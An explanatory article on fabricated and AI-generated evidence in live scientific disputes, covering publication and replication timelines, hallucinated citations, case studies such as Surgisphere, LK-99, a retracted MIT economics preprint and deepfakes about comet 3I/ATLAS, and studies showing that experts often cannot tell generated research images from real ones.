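# Synthetic evidence in live scientific disputes

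## What is synthetic evidence, and why does it matter most while a finding is in dispute?

Synthetic evidence is fabricated material presented as a record of real research. It can be a photograph of a sample, a video of an experiment, a table of measurements, a reference to an earlier study or an entire paper. People faked all of these long before artificial intelligence, but generative AI, software that produces new images or text on request, has made fakes almost free to produce.

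Fakes can mislead people most during a live dispute, the period after someone announces a new finding and before independent work confirms or refutes it. In late July 2023 a start-up in Seoul announced that a compound called LK-99 was a superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance, at room temperature and normal pressure. The news quickly spread around the world (University of Illinois, 2023). By 6 August a video of a levitating sample was circulating, and its author later admitted faking it for attention, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing Superconductor Levitation Video Author Admits Fraud, Takes it Down*. Viewers that week could check it only against some hasty early preprints. Nine days later Harris (2023), in *‘Room-temperature superconductor’ LK-99 fails replication tests*, reported that independent researchers had found no sign of the effect.

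### From announcement to settled finding

Many findings first appear as a preprint, a research paper that its authors post publicly before peer review. Preprint servers do not repeat the experiments. openRxiv (2025), which runs the biology and medicine servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, reports a wait of about 48 hours between submission and posting. VeriXiv, a server with mandatory checks on authorship, ethics and research integrity, takes 15 days on average, according to Gates Open Research's *VeriXiv’s role in shaping preprint publishing*.

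In peer review, a journal editor sends the manuscript to a few specialists, who criticise its methods and reasoning and advise on whether to publish. They work from what the authors wrote and seldom have the means to rerun anything. *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review* (Alvarez-Ponce, Batz and Ramirez Torres, 2026) covers 7.76 million articles and reports a median wait from submission to acceptance of 90 to 118 days, depending on the authors' gender. The wait had hardly changed since 2003. Health-policy journals seem to be slower. *Review and Publication Times and Reporting Across Journals on Health Policy* reports a median of 198 days to a final decision on reviewed papers.

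Readers therefore have only the unreviewed version for months. *Tracking the popularity and outcomes of all bioRxiv preprints* found that, among bioRxiv preprints published in a journal by late 2018, the median gap between preprint and journal article was 166 days, and one in ten took longer than 346 days. *COVID-19-Related manuscripts* (Drzymalla, Yu and colleagues, 2022) found a similar lag of 178 days for preprints about COVID-19, but only 7,712 of the 39,243 it tracked had appeared in a journal. Such counts are probably low, because the records that link preprints to journal articles miss some pairs. A hand check of 120 apparently unpublished bioRxiv preprints found journal versions for more than a third.

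Researchers settle empirical questions mostly through replication, in which others collect new data to see whether the result appears again. How long this takes depends heavily on the experiment. Amateurs as well as professionals could try to make LK-99, a claimed room-temperature superconductor, and Chemistry World reported that several groups had posted their attempts within days of the claim becoming widely known. Less than a month after the preprint, TechCrunch's *It's official* reported that the claim had failed.

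Replication in cancer biology is slow. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. A replication took 197 weeks on average, nearly four years: 30 weeks to design the experiments, 19 to get the plan through review, 12 to prepare, 90 for laboratory work, 24 for analysis and writing, and 22 for review of the result. An informal attempt in a rival laboratory would skip some of the reviewing, but the laboratory work alone took more than a year and a half. The team completed only 50 of the 193 experiments. None of the original papers described its methods fully enough for someone else to follow, and for about a third of the experiments the original authors gave no help or never answered.

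Even a finished replication can leave a finding in dispute. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) tests the statistical methods researchers use to decide whether a replication succeeded, using data from SCORE, a project that replicated 274 effects from the social sciences. At typical sample sizes, the methods could not decide reliably, because one original study and one replication often contain too little information.

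Researchers therefore pool studies. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question that meet stated criteria, and a meta-analysis combines their results into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise studies. This work can't start until there are studies to pool, and it can take longer than planned. Teams reviewing animal experiments expected to need a median of 6.8 months but took 11.5 months to submit a manuscript and 16.2 to publish it, according to *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review of animal studies?*

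A journal can retract, or formally withdraw, a published paper that turns out to be badly wrong or fraudulent. The median time from publication to retraction was 18 months in *Retractions in Rheumatology*, and 31% of the papers took more than three years. For papers on microRNA, small molecules that researchers study as markers of disease, the median was 22 months in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*. These figures leave out bad papers that no journal has yet retracted, so they make the system look better than it is.

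A claim can spread within hours through a clip or a screenshot, while the first solid check arrives weeks later at best. Until then, the public record consists of the announcement and whatever else people have posted, so one convincing fake can make up a large part of it. The same fake would count for much less after a dozen laboratories had reported, although fabricated studies can still distort later analyses that pool the results.

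### The kinds of synthetic evidence

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *AI-enabled image fraud in scientific publications*, distinguish fabrication, where the thing pictured never existed, from falsification, where someone alters a real image, and from plagiarism. Recent cases include both fabrication and falsification. Li (2026), in *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI, tricking even academic journals*, reports that two 2024 papers were retracted over AI-generated figures of biologically impossible structures, and that the New England Journal of Medicine withdrew a paper in April 2026 because someone had used AI to alter a clinical image. AI images of imaginary subjects have also turned up in online teaching and reference resources, according to Laboratory News' *When seeing is no longer believing* (2026).

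Pictures matter so much partly because papers often give readers little else to judge by. For 53 of the 193 cancer experiments, Errington and colleagues found only representative images or graphs in the original paper.

Video reaches a wider public. On 5 August 2026 part of a SpaceX rocket hit the Moon, and a clip that appeared to show the collision went viral. Experts consulted for Full Fact's *Viral video appearing to show SpaceX rocket hitting moon is fake* said the scene did not match the Moon's topography and the clip was probably AI-generated.

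Invented data give readers fewer visible clues. A table can describe patients whom nobody treated or samples that nobody measured, and the published paper usually shows only averages and error bars, which look the same whether or not the data are real. Readers can rarely check the underlying numbers. Errington and colleagues found at least some original data openly available for only four of the 193 experiments they examined.

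A hallucinated reference is a citation, usually written by a language model, to a work that does not exist. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit of such references, published in The Lancet in May 2026. In an interview with the reporter Lin Zichen (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"), he said that they are correctly formatted, name real and well-known researchers in the field, and have a plausible topic and date. Older citation mistakes, such as a wrong page number, still led to a paper that existed.

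A whole fabricated paper can contain every one of these things.

### Who produces it

Some fakes come from hoaxers who want attention and may not care how the dispute ends, like the person who made the LK-99 video. Others come from people with a stake in the answer, such as an author who needs a result to hold up or a competitor who needs it to fail. Gu and colleagues warn of authors who report control groups that never existed or adjust a picture until it meets their expectations, and Errington and colleagues note that science rewards exciting, innovative outcomes. Fakes made by people with a stake are probably the hardest to document, because an outsider who spots a false image still has to show who made it and what they hoped to gain.

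A paper mill is a business that produces fabricated or formulaic papers and sells authorship on them. Its customers want a publication and may hardly care about the subject. Banks (2026) writes in *How scientific publishers are fighting back against fraudulent papermills* that AI and the mills have together given publishers "countless headaches". Mills and data problems were also main reasons for the microRNA retractions. Topaz told Lin about 11 papers in unrelated fields that one journal published within a year, all with the same two names among the authors. Together they contained 15 fabricated references. Topaz did not attribute them to a mill, but found this kind of batch more worrying than any single bad paper.

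Careless authors accept AI output without checking it properly, though they don't mean to deceive anyone. Topaz, for example, used a chatbot to polish a commentary and went through all the citations because he knew that such tools invent things, but a journal editor still found an invented reference that the tool had added. The reference still counts as synthetic evidence because the reference list presents an invented work as a real one.

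Decent evidence suggests that carelessness accounts for much of the problem with references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched scholarly databases for 111 million references and counted how many more went unmatched than before language models came into use. The missing works are thinly spread across manuscripts, not clustered in a few as they should be if a few fraudsters were responsible. Among papers in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical articles, the share with some unmatched references, but no more than 10%, grew by 1.43 percentage points. The share with half or more unmatched grew by only 0.018 points. We would expect this pattern if authors accepted lists of suggestions and missed the bad ones, though it cannot show anybody's intentions. Topaz likewise told Lin that the Lancet audit measured the problem without establishing its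 cause, and that paper mills and weak journal checks add to it.

### Legitimate uses

Researchers often use AI without deceiving anyone. They generate illustrations, make synthetic data and prepare teaching material, as Li points out, and what matters is how they present the result. An AI illustration of a cell becomes synthetic evidence if the caption calls it a microscope image. Simulated data let a statistician test a method before the real measurements come in, but they become a problem when someone reports them as measurements. Li wants researchers to state whether an image is an observation, a simulation or an illustration, and whether AI generated or modified it. Disclosure does not necessarily make researchers less credible, at least with some audiences. In research by Li and colleagues, people familiar with AI tools were more likely to see disclosure as a sign of transparency.

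Help with language is also legitimate, but Topaz warns in a commentary that it easily turns into something else. Researchers took up language models as writing aids in early 2023, yet Zhao and colleagues date the steepest rise in hallucinated references to mid-2024. Topaz attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days that biomedical papers take to get from submission to publication, but this can't fully explain it, because preprint servers, where papers appear within days, show the same late rise. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tools changed, and that newer assistants search the web and write the citations themselves. If so, letting a model do the reading is riskier than letting it polish the prose.

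### How a model produces an image or a reference

A generative model is a program that learns the patterns in many examples and then produces new items that fit them. An image model trains on many pictures, usually with captions, and stores a huge set of adjusted numbers rather than the pictures themselves. Given a written request, called a prompt, a typical model starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a picture that fits the words. Different noise gives a different picture, even for the same prompt. A language model produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or word fragment is likely to come next and picking one. Unless it has a search tool, it answers a request for a reference with likely surnames, a likely title and a likely year, without looking the paper up. Zhao and colleagues found that when invented references name real people, those people have 68.8% more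 publications than the people named in comparable genuine references, presumably because models are more likely to produce prominent names.

The output therefore copies no single original, although models sometimes reproduce material that appeared often in their training data. Gu and colleagues explain that older image fraud left traces a checker could look for, such as the same patch of cells appearing twice or irregularities where someone had edited the picture. An image that a model samples from noise has no duplicate to find and no edited region. They were writing in 2022 about an earlier family of image models, but their reasoning also applies to models that work from prompts.

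### Two ways to do harm

People may believe false evidence, or they may dismiss genuine evidence as possibly fake. Li traces both errors to the shortcuts people use to judge a scientific picture, which are technical polish, a trusted source and agreement with what they already think. Anyone can now produce a polished picture, and pictures lose their source as they circulate online, so people rely on their prior beliefs. They easily accept a fabricated image that confirms those beliefs and can dismiss as AI-generated an authentic one that challenges them. Li argues this from research on how people judge visuals and gives no figures for how often these errors happen.

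Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, shared the clip of the Moon collision before saying that it was not real. Viewers could mistake the clip for real footage, but a rocket part did hit the Moon, so somebody who learns that the video is fake might reasonably start to doubt the event. Astronomers could confirm the impact independently. A laboratory that posts a genuine video of a surprising result in the first week of a dispute has no such confirmation yet, and it may be unable to refute a sceptic who calls the video AI-generated until other laboratories have repeated the work.

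## What happened when fakes entered real scientific disputes?

Fakes have done much more damage in some scientific disputes than in others. In May 2020, a hospital dataset that no outsider could inspect halted drug trials in several countries. In late 2024, an apparently invented company experiment impressed leading economists and appeared in reports for governments. Faked videos about LK-99 in 2023 and the interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS in 2025 fooled people on social media but hardly affected the research. Only the comet fakes were clearly made with generative AI.

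### Hydroxychloroquine and the Surgisphere data, 2020

In the spring of 2020 nobody knew whether hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, helped people with COVID-19. Several groups had started randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to the drug or to ordinary care. On 22 May The Lancet published an analysis of the records of 96,032 hospital patients from six continents, whose doctors had chosen their treatment. The paper reported about 30% more deaths, and more disturbances of heart rhythm, among patients who had received hydroxychloroquine or its close relative chloroquine. The records came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the paper's four authors.

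Trials stopped within days. The World Health Organization (WHO) paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of Solidarity, its international trial of COVID-19 treatments, the day after the paper appeared, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Organization pauses hydroxychloroquine arm of multinational COVID-19 treatments trial*. France halted its trials and changed its national advice on the drug. AusDoc's *Accusations fly over ‘integrity’ of Lancet hydroxychloroquine study* reports that an Australasian trial also paused. *Effect of hydroxychloroquine on COVID-19 prevention in cancer patients undergoing treatment* reports that an Iranian trial stopped recruiting less than three weeks after it began because of an article against hydroxychloroquine, which, given the timing, was probably the Lancet paper.

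The British regulator asked for all hydroxychloroquine trials in the country to be paused. One of them, COPCOV, was testing whether the drug could protect hospital staff from infection, and had started enrolling in Britain only the day before the paper came out. COPCOV's researchers were among the first to suspect the data. According to the Mahidol Oxford Tropical Medicine Research Unit in Thailand, its statistician James Watson took his doubts to the blog of Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, while colleagues looked into Surgisphere.

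On 28 May, six days after publication, more than 200 clinicians, statisticians and ethicists signed an open letter to the authors and the journal's editor, *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (Watson and colleagues, 2020). The most damaging of its ten objections compared the dataset with outside figures. The paper reported more deaths in five Australian hospitals than had occurred in all Australian hospitals in the same period. For its African data to be correct, nearly 25% of all COVID-19 cases and 40% of all deaths on the continent would have had to occur in hospitals linked to Surgisphere, and all of those hospitals would have needed monitoring equipment that could record runs of abnormal heartbeats a few seconds long.

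One objection relied only on the paper itself. A confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, and for death rates it narrows as the number of deaths grows. The intervals for Australia were so narrow that they would have required about twice as many deaths as the authors reported.

Surgisphere answered that it had misclassified one Asian hospital as Australian. When asked for the data, Mandeep Mehra, the lead author, replied that agreements with governments and hospitals did not allow him to share them. MORU then found that an earlier paper in the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), which also used Surgisphere's records, implied more hospitalised COVID-19 patients in Britain and Turkey than either country had. By 3 June both journals had published an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers about a paper in doubt.

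Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) report in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* that they arranged an independent review, but the reviewers withdrew after Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, citing client confidentiality. The three researchers said they could no longer vouch for the data, and The Lancet retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after publishing it. NEJM retracted the other paper a little over an hour later.

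The retraction doesn't prove that anyone invented the records, because the reviewers never saw them. But it's hard to see how genuine records could contradict national death counts so badly, and data that nobody may inspect is little more useful than invented data to researchers deciding whether to continue a trial. No one has suggested that AI played any part, and ChatGPT was not released until more than two years later.

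The WHO resumed its trial on 3 June, as Offord reported in *Concerns Build About Surgisphere Corporation's Dataset*. By then Solidarity had recruited more than 3,500 patients in 35 countries, according to CIDRAP's *Global COVID-19 total nears 6.5 million as WHO lifts pause*. On 5 June the investigators of RECOVERY, a large British trial, announced that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among hospital patients, and they stopped enrolling people in the trial's hydroxychloroquine arm (*COVID-19 therapeutics*). The WHO ended its own on 17 June because its data and RECOVERY's agreed, as it explained in *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19): Solidarity Trial and hydroxychloroquine* (2020).

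The Surgisphere paper interrupted research on treatment but did not determine its conclusion. The damage to research on prevention probably lasted longer. The British regulator had still not let COPCOV resume when MORU wrote its account, at least four days after the retraction. According to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*, an early preprint also relied on Surgisphere's records to support ivermectin, another drug with disputed benefits against COVID-19.

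### LK-99, 2023

The dispute over LK-99 began with real measurements that the discoverers had misread. On 22 July 2023 Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and colleagues posted two preprints with a recipe for the material and data that seemed to show superconductivity. They also released a video of a sample floating over a magnet. Superconductors float this way because they expel magnetic fields, which is called the Meissner effect. But other materials float too, and Scientific American's *Viral New Superconductivity Claims Leave Many Scientists Skeptical* gave graphite as an example, so even a genuine video could not have settled whether LK-99 was a superconductor.

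Specialists found problems by reading the preprints. Doug Natelson, a physicist at Rice University, noticed during an interview with Scientific American that both papers plotted the same magnetic data, but with a scale about 7,000 times larger in one than in the other. The mismatch proved nothing and could easily have been carelessness, but it gave physicists a reason to wait for replications.

Two students at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan posted a video, nearly four minutes long, of a tiny LK-99 crystal they had made. It drew millions of views overnight, the South China Morning Post reported in *Could Chinese team's viral LK-99 video offer clue*. A later video, which supposedly showed a sample from a Beijing university following a magnet through the air, was a hoax, and its author apologised on 7 August. Tom's Hardware pointed out that at least two other videos,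 from universities in Wuhan, had not been withdrawn or disproved, and that a better-looking video could also be fake. It reported no use of AI in the hoax, and the video generators of mid-2023 were still crude.

The genuine clips may have misled people more than the fake. Viewers needed an explanation of the physics, because the clips showed real events and no confession or forensic check could have corrected the impression they gave. Shuang Jia and colleagues at Peking University got a few small flakes of their own sample to levitate and found that all of them contained ferromagnetic material, which responds to a magnet much as iron does. Harris describes this result and a purer Indian sample that was diamagnetic, meaning it became magnetised in the opposite direction to the field. Diamagnetic objects, including frogs and strawberries, can levitate over a strong enough magnet.

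The sudden drop in electrical resistance still had to be explained. The Korean team had placed it at 104.8 °C. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, told Nature in *How science sleuths showed LK-99 isn’t a superconductor* (2023) that he recognised the number. Copper sulfide, a by-product of the recipe, changes its crystal structure at about that temperature. Researchers in Beijing then showed that the resistance of a mixture of LK-99 and copper sulfide drops sharply near that temperature without superconductivity. Michael Fuhrer, a physicist at Monash University, told Harris this was the final nail in the coffin.

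Nothing suggests that the hoax changed what any laboratory did. Research groups were working from the recipe, and several had reported results before the fake appeared. But the videos and the excitement did cause problems. Andrei Bernevig, a theorist at Princeton whose group studied the material's structure, told Harris that social media had been completely detrimental to progress in the field. The editors of Nature Physics thought ordinary peer review might have spared others the effort of replication, according to Horizons' *How a sham superconductor created physics fans*.

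These complaints are mostly about the original claim and the way it spread. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, saw a cry for attention and errors that a first-year student should have caught, while Fuhrer thought competent scientists had fooled themselves. Either way, laboratories spent their time on a mistaken claim, and the outright fake was a minor part of the episode.

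### The Toner-Rodgers preprint, 2024 to 2025

Economists disagree about how much AI speeds up research and which researchers gain from it. Good evidence was scarce in 2024, when Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student at MIT, presented what looked like an ideal experiment. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* reported that a large American firm had given 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool for discovering materials, in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, and patent filings rose by 39%. The best researchers reportedly nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third hardly benefited. The paper also described a survey in which 82% of the scientists said they had become less satisfied with their work.

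The preprint's findings may have been more believable because they didn't neatly fit anyone's expectations. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, that two of the student's mentors held opposite views. David Autor hoped AI would help less skilled workers catch up, while the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu doubted it would do much for productivity. The preprint partly contradicted both economists, and both praised it publicly.

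The student presented the work in November 2024 at the National Bureau of Economic Research, the leading American organisation in the field, and it was cited in testimony to Congress that month. Nature, The Atlantic and The Wall Street Journal covered it. According to *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a materials scientist's post on the blog The BS Detector, the student's website said that The Quarterly Journal of Economics, a top journal, had asked for a revised version. Such a request usually means the reviewers found no fatal flaw.

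The first known challenge came from Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon. To him, the tool seemed too good for the date when the firm had supposedly introduced it. He could think of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. On 5 January 2025 he wrote to Autor and Acemoglu, who began to investigate. At the end of that month Corning filed a complaint over the web address corningresearch.com, and the UN agency that handles such disputes found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. The two professors took the matter to MIT's disciplinary committee in February.

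While MIT conducted its inquiry confidentially, people continued to rely on the preprint. Toner-Rodgers presented it at a workshop on 5 March. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists two official bodies that referred to it, the Congressional Research Service in a report of 27 March and the European Central Bank in a text of 1 April. On 16 May, more than four months after Elkan's email, MIT published *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), which states that the university has no confidence in the data or the research. Acemoglu and Autor added that they were speaking out because the paper was already affecting discussions and projections about AI and science.

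Even then, MIT could not remove the preprint from the server arXiv, where the student had posted it. MIT understood the rules to mean that only an author can ask for a withdrawal, and Toner-Rodgers had not followed its instruction to do so. The university could only ask arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn.

MIT has not published what it found, so the case that the data were invented rests mainly on reporting. Corning and 3M both told Dugan and Lahart that they had neither run the experiment nor shared data with Toner-Rodgers. The two reporters also found differences between drafts of the paper. The scientists worked in 421 teams in the April 2024 draft and 221 in the September draft, and the share of idea generation done by AI fell from more than three-quarters to 57%. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that he had only faked an agreement to use them after the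 company wanted to pull out. The denials from Corning and 3M make this hard to believe, unless the data came from a third company that has kept silent.

The preprint contained warning signs, though The BS Detector listed them only in hindsight, on the day of MIT's statement. Nearly every measure improved, and nearly every improvement was highly significant, whereas a real trial in a large company would probably give some muddled results. The preprint also scored the novelty of alloys, polymers and other materials on one scale, even though similarity between two alloys means something quite different from similarity between two polymers. A materials scientist could have noticed this, but most of the early readers were economists. But *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted* was written by a physicist who works on computational materials science, had noticed that the preprint was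 weak in that area, and still took its findings at face value.

In this case the fake affected what people believed and cited more than what they did in the laboratory. The same physicist counted dozens of academic citations by May 2025. No trial stopped, but researchers used a number that probably was not based on real data. Although the paper was about AI, nobody has shown that AI produced the data. Its author reported using a language model to classify the scientists' tasks, which is a legitimate use if the tasks exist.

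### The comet 3I/ATLAS, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025 astronomers announced 3I/ATLAS, the third object known to have entered the solar system from interstellar space. Nearly all of them considered it a comet because it released water vapour and carbon dioxide as comets do. The physicist Avi Loeb thought it might be artificial. He pointed to the alignment of its path with the plane of the planets and watched for any acceleration that the comet's own gases could not explain. Although the scientific disagreement was lopsided, the question was open and exciting enough for other people to exploit.

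By late October, deepfakes were circulating, videos in which AI imitates a real person's face and voice. *Is AI the Real Threat?*, in International Business Times UK, describes fake videos in which the physicists Michio Kaku and Brian Cox appeared to confirm that the comet was an alien spacecraft and that NASA was hiding this. Some clips also claimed that it was sending energy to Mars and the Sun. On 28 October, Kaku disowned the videos and asked YouTube and TikTok to respond faster to removal requests, while Cox complained that YouTube was "bloody slow". TikTok then said it was removing the videos, and YouTube reportedly took down several.

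Next, a YouTube channel under Loeb's name posted AI-generated videos in which he seemed to give updates on the comet, many of them false. Followers who knew he had recently been injured noticed that his face showed no trace of it and that the clock behind him never moved, and they alerted him. He contacted YouTube, which removed the channel for impersonation. By then, according to International Business Times UK's *YouTube Takes Down AI-Generated 3I/ATLAS Channel To Fight Misinformation*, a report about his research had already used one of the videos as material.

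Not all the fakes needed AI. On 26 October an Instagram user posted a colourful, beaded shape as a time-lapse of comet 3I/ATLAS from the Gemini North telescope in Hawaii. Thompson, in *Video Clip Does NOT Show Timelapse Of Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS*, compared it with the picture the observatory had released, which looked nothing like it. She could not trace the clip, but similar images showed microscopic organisms, so it may well have been real footage with a false caption. Google's AI answer helped spread the error by identifying the clip as the comet.

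The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which represents about 13,000 professional astronomers, responded with a global campaign on 23 February 2026, citing the number of public inquiries and the rapid spread of misinformation. It published a web page with checked information, videos and answers to common questions, and asked its national coordinators to adapt them for local audiences (IAU, 2026). The campaign started more than seven months after the comet's discovery and two months after its closest approach to Earth on 19 December. By then, much of the public excitement had presumably passed. The announcement did not include any measure of whether such material changes minds.

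The videos, including a deepfake of Brian Cox, contributed nothing to astronomers' calculations of the comet's orbit. By February, observers had sent the IAU's Minor Planet Center more than 4,000 observations, enough to confirm that the comet would come nowhere near Earth. The fakes did take up scientists' time, and perhaps reduced the trust that lets the public recognise an expert.

### Did data mislead researchers, and video the public?

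In these cases, two sets of apparently invented data changed what researchers did or believed, while fake videos mostly affected the public. But this pattern comes from only four cases, all of them fakes that somebody exposed, so it leaves out any invented dataset that nobody questioned. The data also came with the authority of The Lancet and MIT, while the videos came from strangers on social media. Researchers might have been just as dismissive of a spreadsheet posted anonymously on Bilibili, the Chinese video site where the LK-99 hoax appeared.

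A better explanation is probably that outsiders could check some claims but not others. Any competent laboratory could try the LK-99 recipe, and anyone with a good telescope could look at the comet. Surgisphere's records and the unnamed company's experiment were private, so readers had to rely on the reputations of the co-authors or mentors. MORU drew the same lesson in June 2020 and recommended that medical and scientific journals stop accepting papers based on inaccessible data. MIT's economists began to discuss closer scrutiny of students' raw data only five years later, after their own case.

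The speed of exposure fits this explanation. Surgisphere's dataset named real places with published death counts, and it threatened trials whose leaders had good reason to check it closely. The Lancet retracted the paper in under two weeks. The materials company was unnamed, so outsiders had no figures to compare, and no one's work stopped because of the result. The public correction came more than five months after the preprint first appeared. The LK-99 hoax ended within a day or so only because its author confessed.

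If this is right, a picture could mislead scientists as easily as a table when it shows something only its maker has seen. Cases from 2026 suggest this, though in none of them did a fake image decide a live dispute. In April, NEJM withdrew a paper containing an AI-altered clinical image that had got past the journal's editors. A photograph of a single patient is about as hard for an outsider to reproduce as Surgisphere's database.

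In mid-September 2026, Nikon's microscope division named a video by Ning Xu, an optical engineer at the National University of Singapore, the winner of its annual contest for films taken through a microscope. The video showed the beating hairs on lung tissue from a child with a rare airway disease. *Contest-Winning Microscope Video Is Full of AI Confabulations, Scientists Say* (McKay, 2026) reports that scientists soon pointed out serious discrepancies, including coloured structures that no one could identify. Xu said he had used AI to process real footage. Nikon re-examined the entry, and Xu lost the title by mid-October, according to TechSpot's *Nikon photography contest winner loses title after scientists spot telltale signs* (2026).

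The judges missed AI alterations that specialists spotted within weeks, so AI-altered video can evidently fool people who know microscopes. But the judges were rewarding beauty, and no treatment or theory depended on the film. The tissue was real, but the software had added detail that the microscope never recorded, so a researcher studying the disease could have drawn conclusions from structures that were not there.

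Other events of 2026 fit the original pattern better. In August, a fake clip of the Moon impact fooled viewers online but not the experts who examined it. That month, Retraction Watch's *Princeton student says she did not conduct the experiments* (2026) described a retracted paper whose student author said she had not conducted its experiments. Journals had again published results that readers could not verify from the page. Retraction Watch also noted the retraction of a study claiming that ChatGPT improves learning, a question still in dispute, but a retraction alone doesn't mean anyone fabricated the data.

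No documented case yet involves a dataset invented with AI that changed the course of a live dispute. This is only weak reassurance, because exposing a fake doesn't necessarily reveal how it was made. Readers caught the Surgisphere and Toner-Rodgers data through outside facts, such as death counts and a company's denial, which would have exposed an AI-made table equally well.

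## Can people or software tell a generated scientific image from a real one?

Before generative AI, investigators mostly caught image fraud by finding duplicated patches or the straight lines that often showed where someone had joined two pictures. A checker could put the matching patches side by side, and even an editor who knew little about the field could see the problem.

*Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data* (Hartung, Reuter and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies that found reused or duplicated images in 3.8% of 20,621 articles and 6.1% of 960. It also cites an automated scan of 760,000 articles that estimated the rate of fraudulent image use at 0.6%. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist and integrity consultant who used to find duplicates by eye, now also uses Imagetwin and Proofig. These programs compare a paper's images with millions of published ones, according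 to Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026).

Forgers have long favoured the western blot, a standard image of protein bands. *GAN-Blot* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers separate the proteins in a sample by weight, transfer them to a membrane and use antibodies to make a particular protein visible. Each sample has its own vertical lane, where the protein appears as a dark horizontal band. The process can take several days and produces a row of grey smudges on a paler background. Genuine blots can have faint bands, smooth backgrounds and blurred edges, so these features don't prove that a blot is fake, even though they would look artificial in an everyday photograph.

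A blot that a model generates from scratch may have no duplicated or spliced parts. The old signs of editing "are gone", the image-integrity consultant Mike Rossner told Chemistry World. In remarks quoted in The Week's *How AI-generated images are threatening science*, Bik said she sees many papers with blots that do not look real, but there is "no smoking gun", and she can't write to an editor just because a picture looks weird.

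### How well people do

The best-known crude example is an AI-generated illustration of a rat with giant testicles, which *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published in 2024. Chemistry World calls it almost laughably easy to spot, but the journal retracted the paper only after publication. The rat was a drawing, and generated images that stand in for experimental data are much harder to recognise.

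Hartung and colleagues showed each of 816 students at German universities 16 microscope images of mouse kidney tissue, eight genuine and eight generated by Stable Diffusion, a widely available image model. The 290 students who had never seen such images were right 54.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 526 who had seen them during a biomedical degree were right 69.3% of the time. Both groups identified generated and genuine images about equally well. Ten students, all from the biomedical group, classified all 16 images correctly.

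The "experts" in the paper's title were therefore mostly undergraduates, and an experienced pathologist might do better. But the students knew that some images were fake, whereas a peer reviewer usually has no such warning and may know little about the technique. The quality of the fakes also mattered. Students correctly identified fakes from a model given very few example slides more often than they identified genuine tissue, but they identified fakes from a model given more examples less often.

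Nanoscientists rely on microscope images to show the size, shape and uniformity of particles. Chemistry World reports that Nadiia Davydiuk, a PhD researcher in Dresden, generated such images with ChatGPT, and that neither her group leader nor a colleague in Melbourne could tell them from real ones. One image showed what the team named "nano-cheetos", twisted tubes of a material that does not exist.

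Davydiuk, Krieg and colleagues (2025) surveyed 250 scientists for *The rising danger of AI-generated images in nanomaterials science*. Reeves-McLaren (2026), in *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, puts the experts' accuracy at 40–51% and equates it with chance. That comparison is a little too simple because participants could also answer "unsure", according to CUI: Advanced Imaging of Matter (2025), a research cluster at the University of Hamburg. A score of 40% may therefore include many people who declined to guess. Chemistry World describes the test as using pairs of real and fake images, while CUI says each participant saw either the real image or the generated version. Both report that the scientists could not reliably pick out the fakes.

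Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, tested fakes that would change a paper's conclusion, which is closer to a live dispute. They took 52 authentic images from 16 published studies, showing either western blots or tumours grown under the skin of laboratory animals. They then used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to make a counterpart of each in which the result appeared reversed. The judges were 24 researchers with PhDs and more than five years' experience, all active peer reviewers who knew these kinds of image well.

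Participants were right 50.5% of the time. They judged 38.5% of the fakes and 38.5% of the genuine images to be fake, so their suspicion was no evidence that an image was fake. The study was small and covered only two kinds of image, and Luo and colleagues had discarded the failed fakes beforehand, as a forger presumably would.

Specialists do better with some material. In *Assessing realism of artificial intelligence-generated colorectal polyp images*, 53 physicians from 14 countries, most of whom had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies, judged whether pictures of growths in the colon were real or generated. They were right 73% of the time, correctly identifying 66% of the generated images and 80% of the real ones.

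Seniority alone may not help people identify generated images. *When expertise fails* reports a small test with pictures of the skin condition vitiligo, in which eight of nine trainee dermatologists spotted the one generated image, compared with eight of 22 experienced colleagues. A test with a single fake is weak evidence about fakes in general, but the result is a reason not to settle such questions by asking the most senior person.

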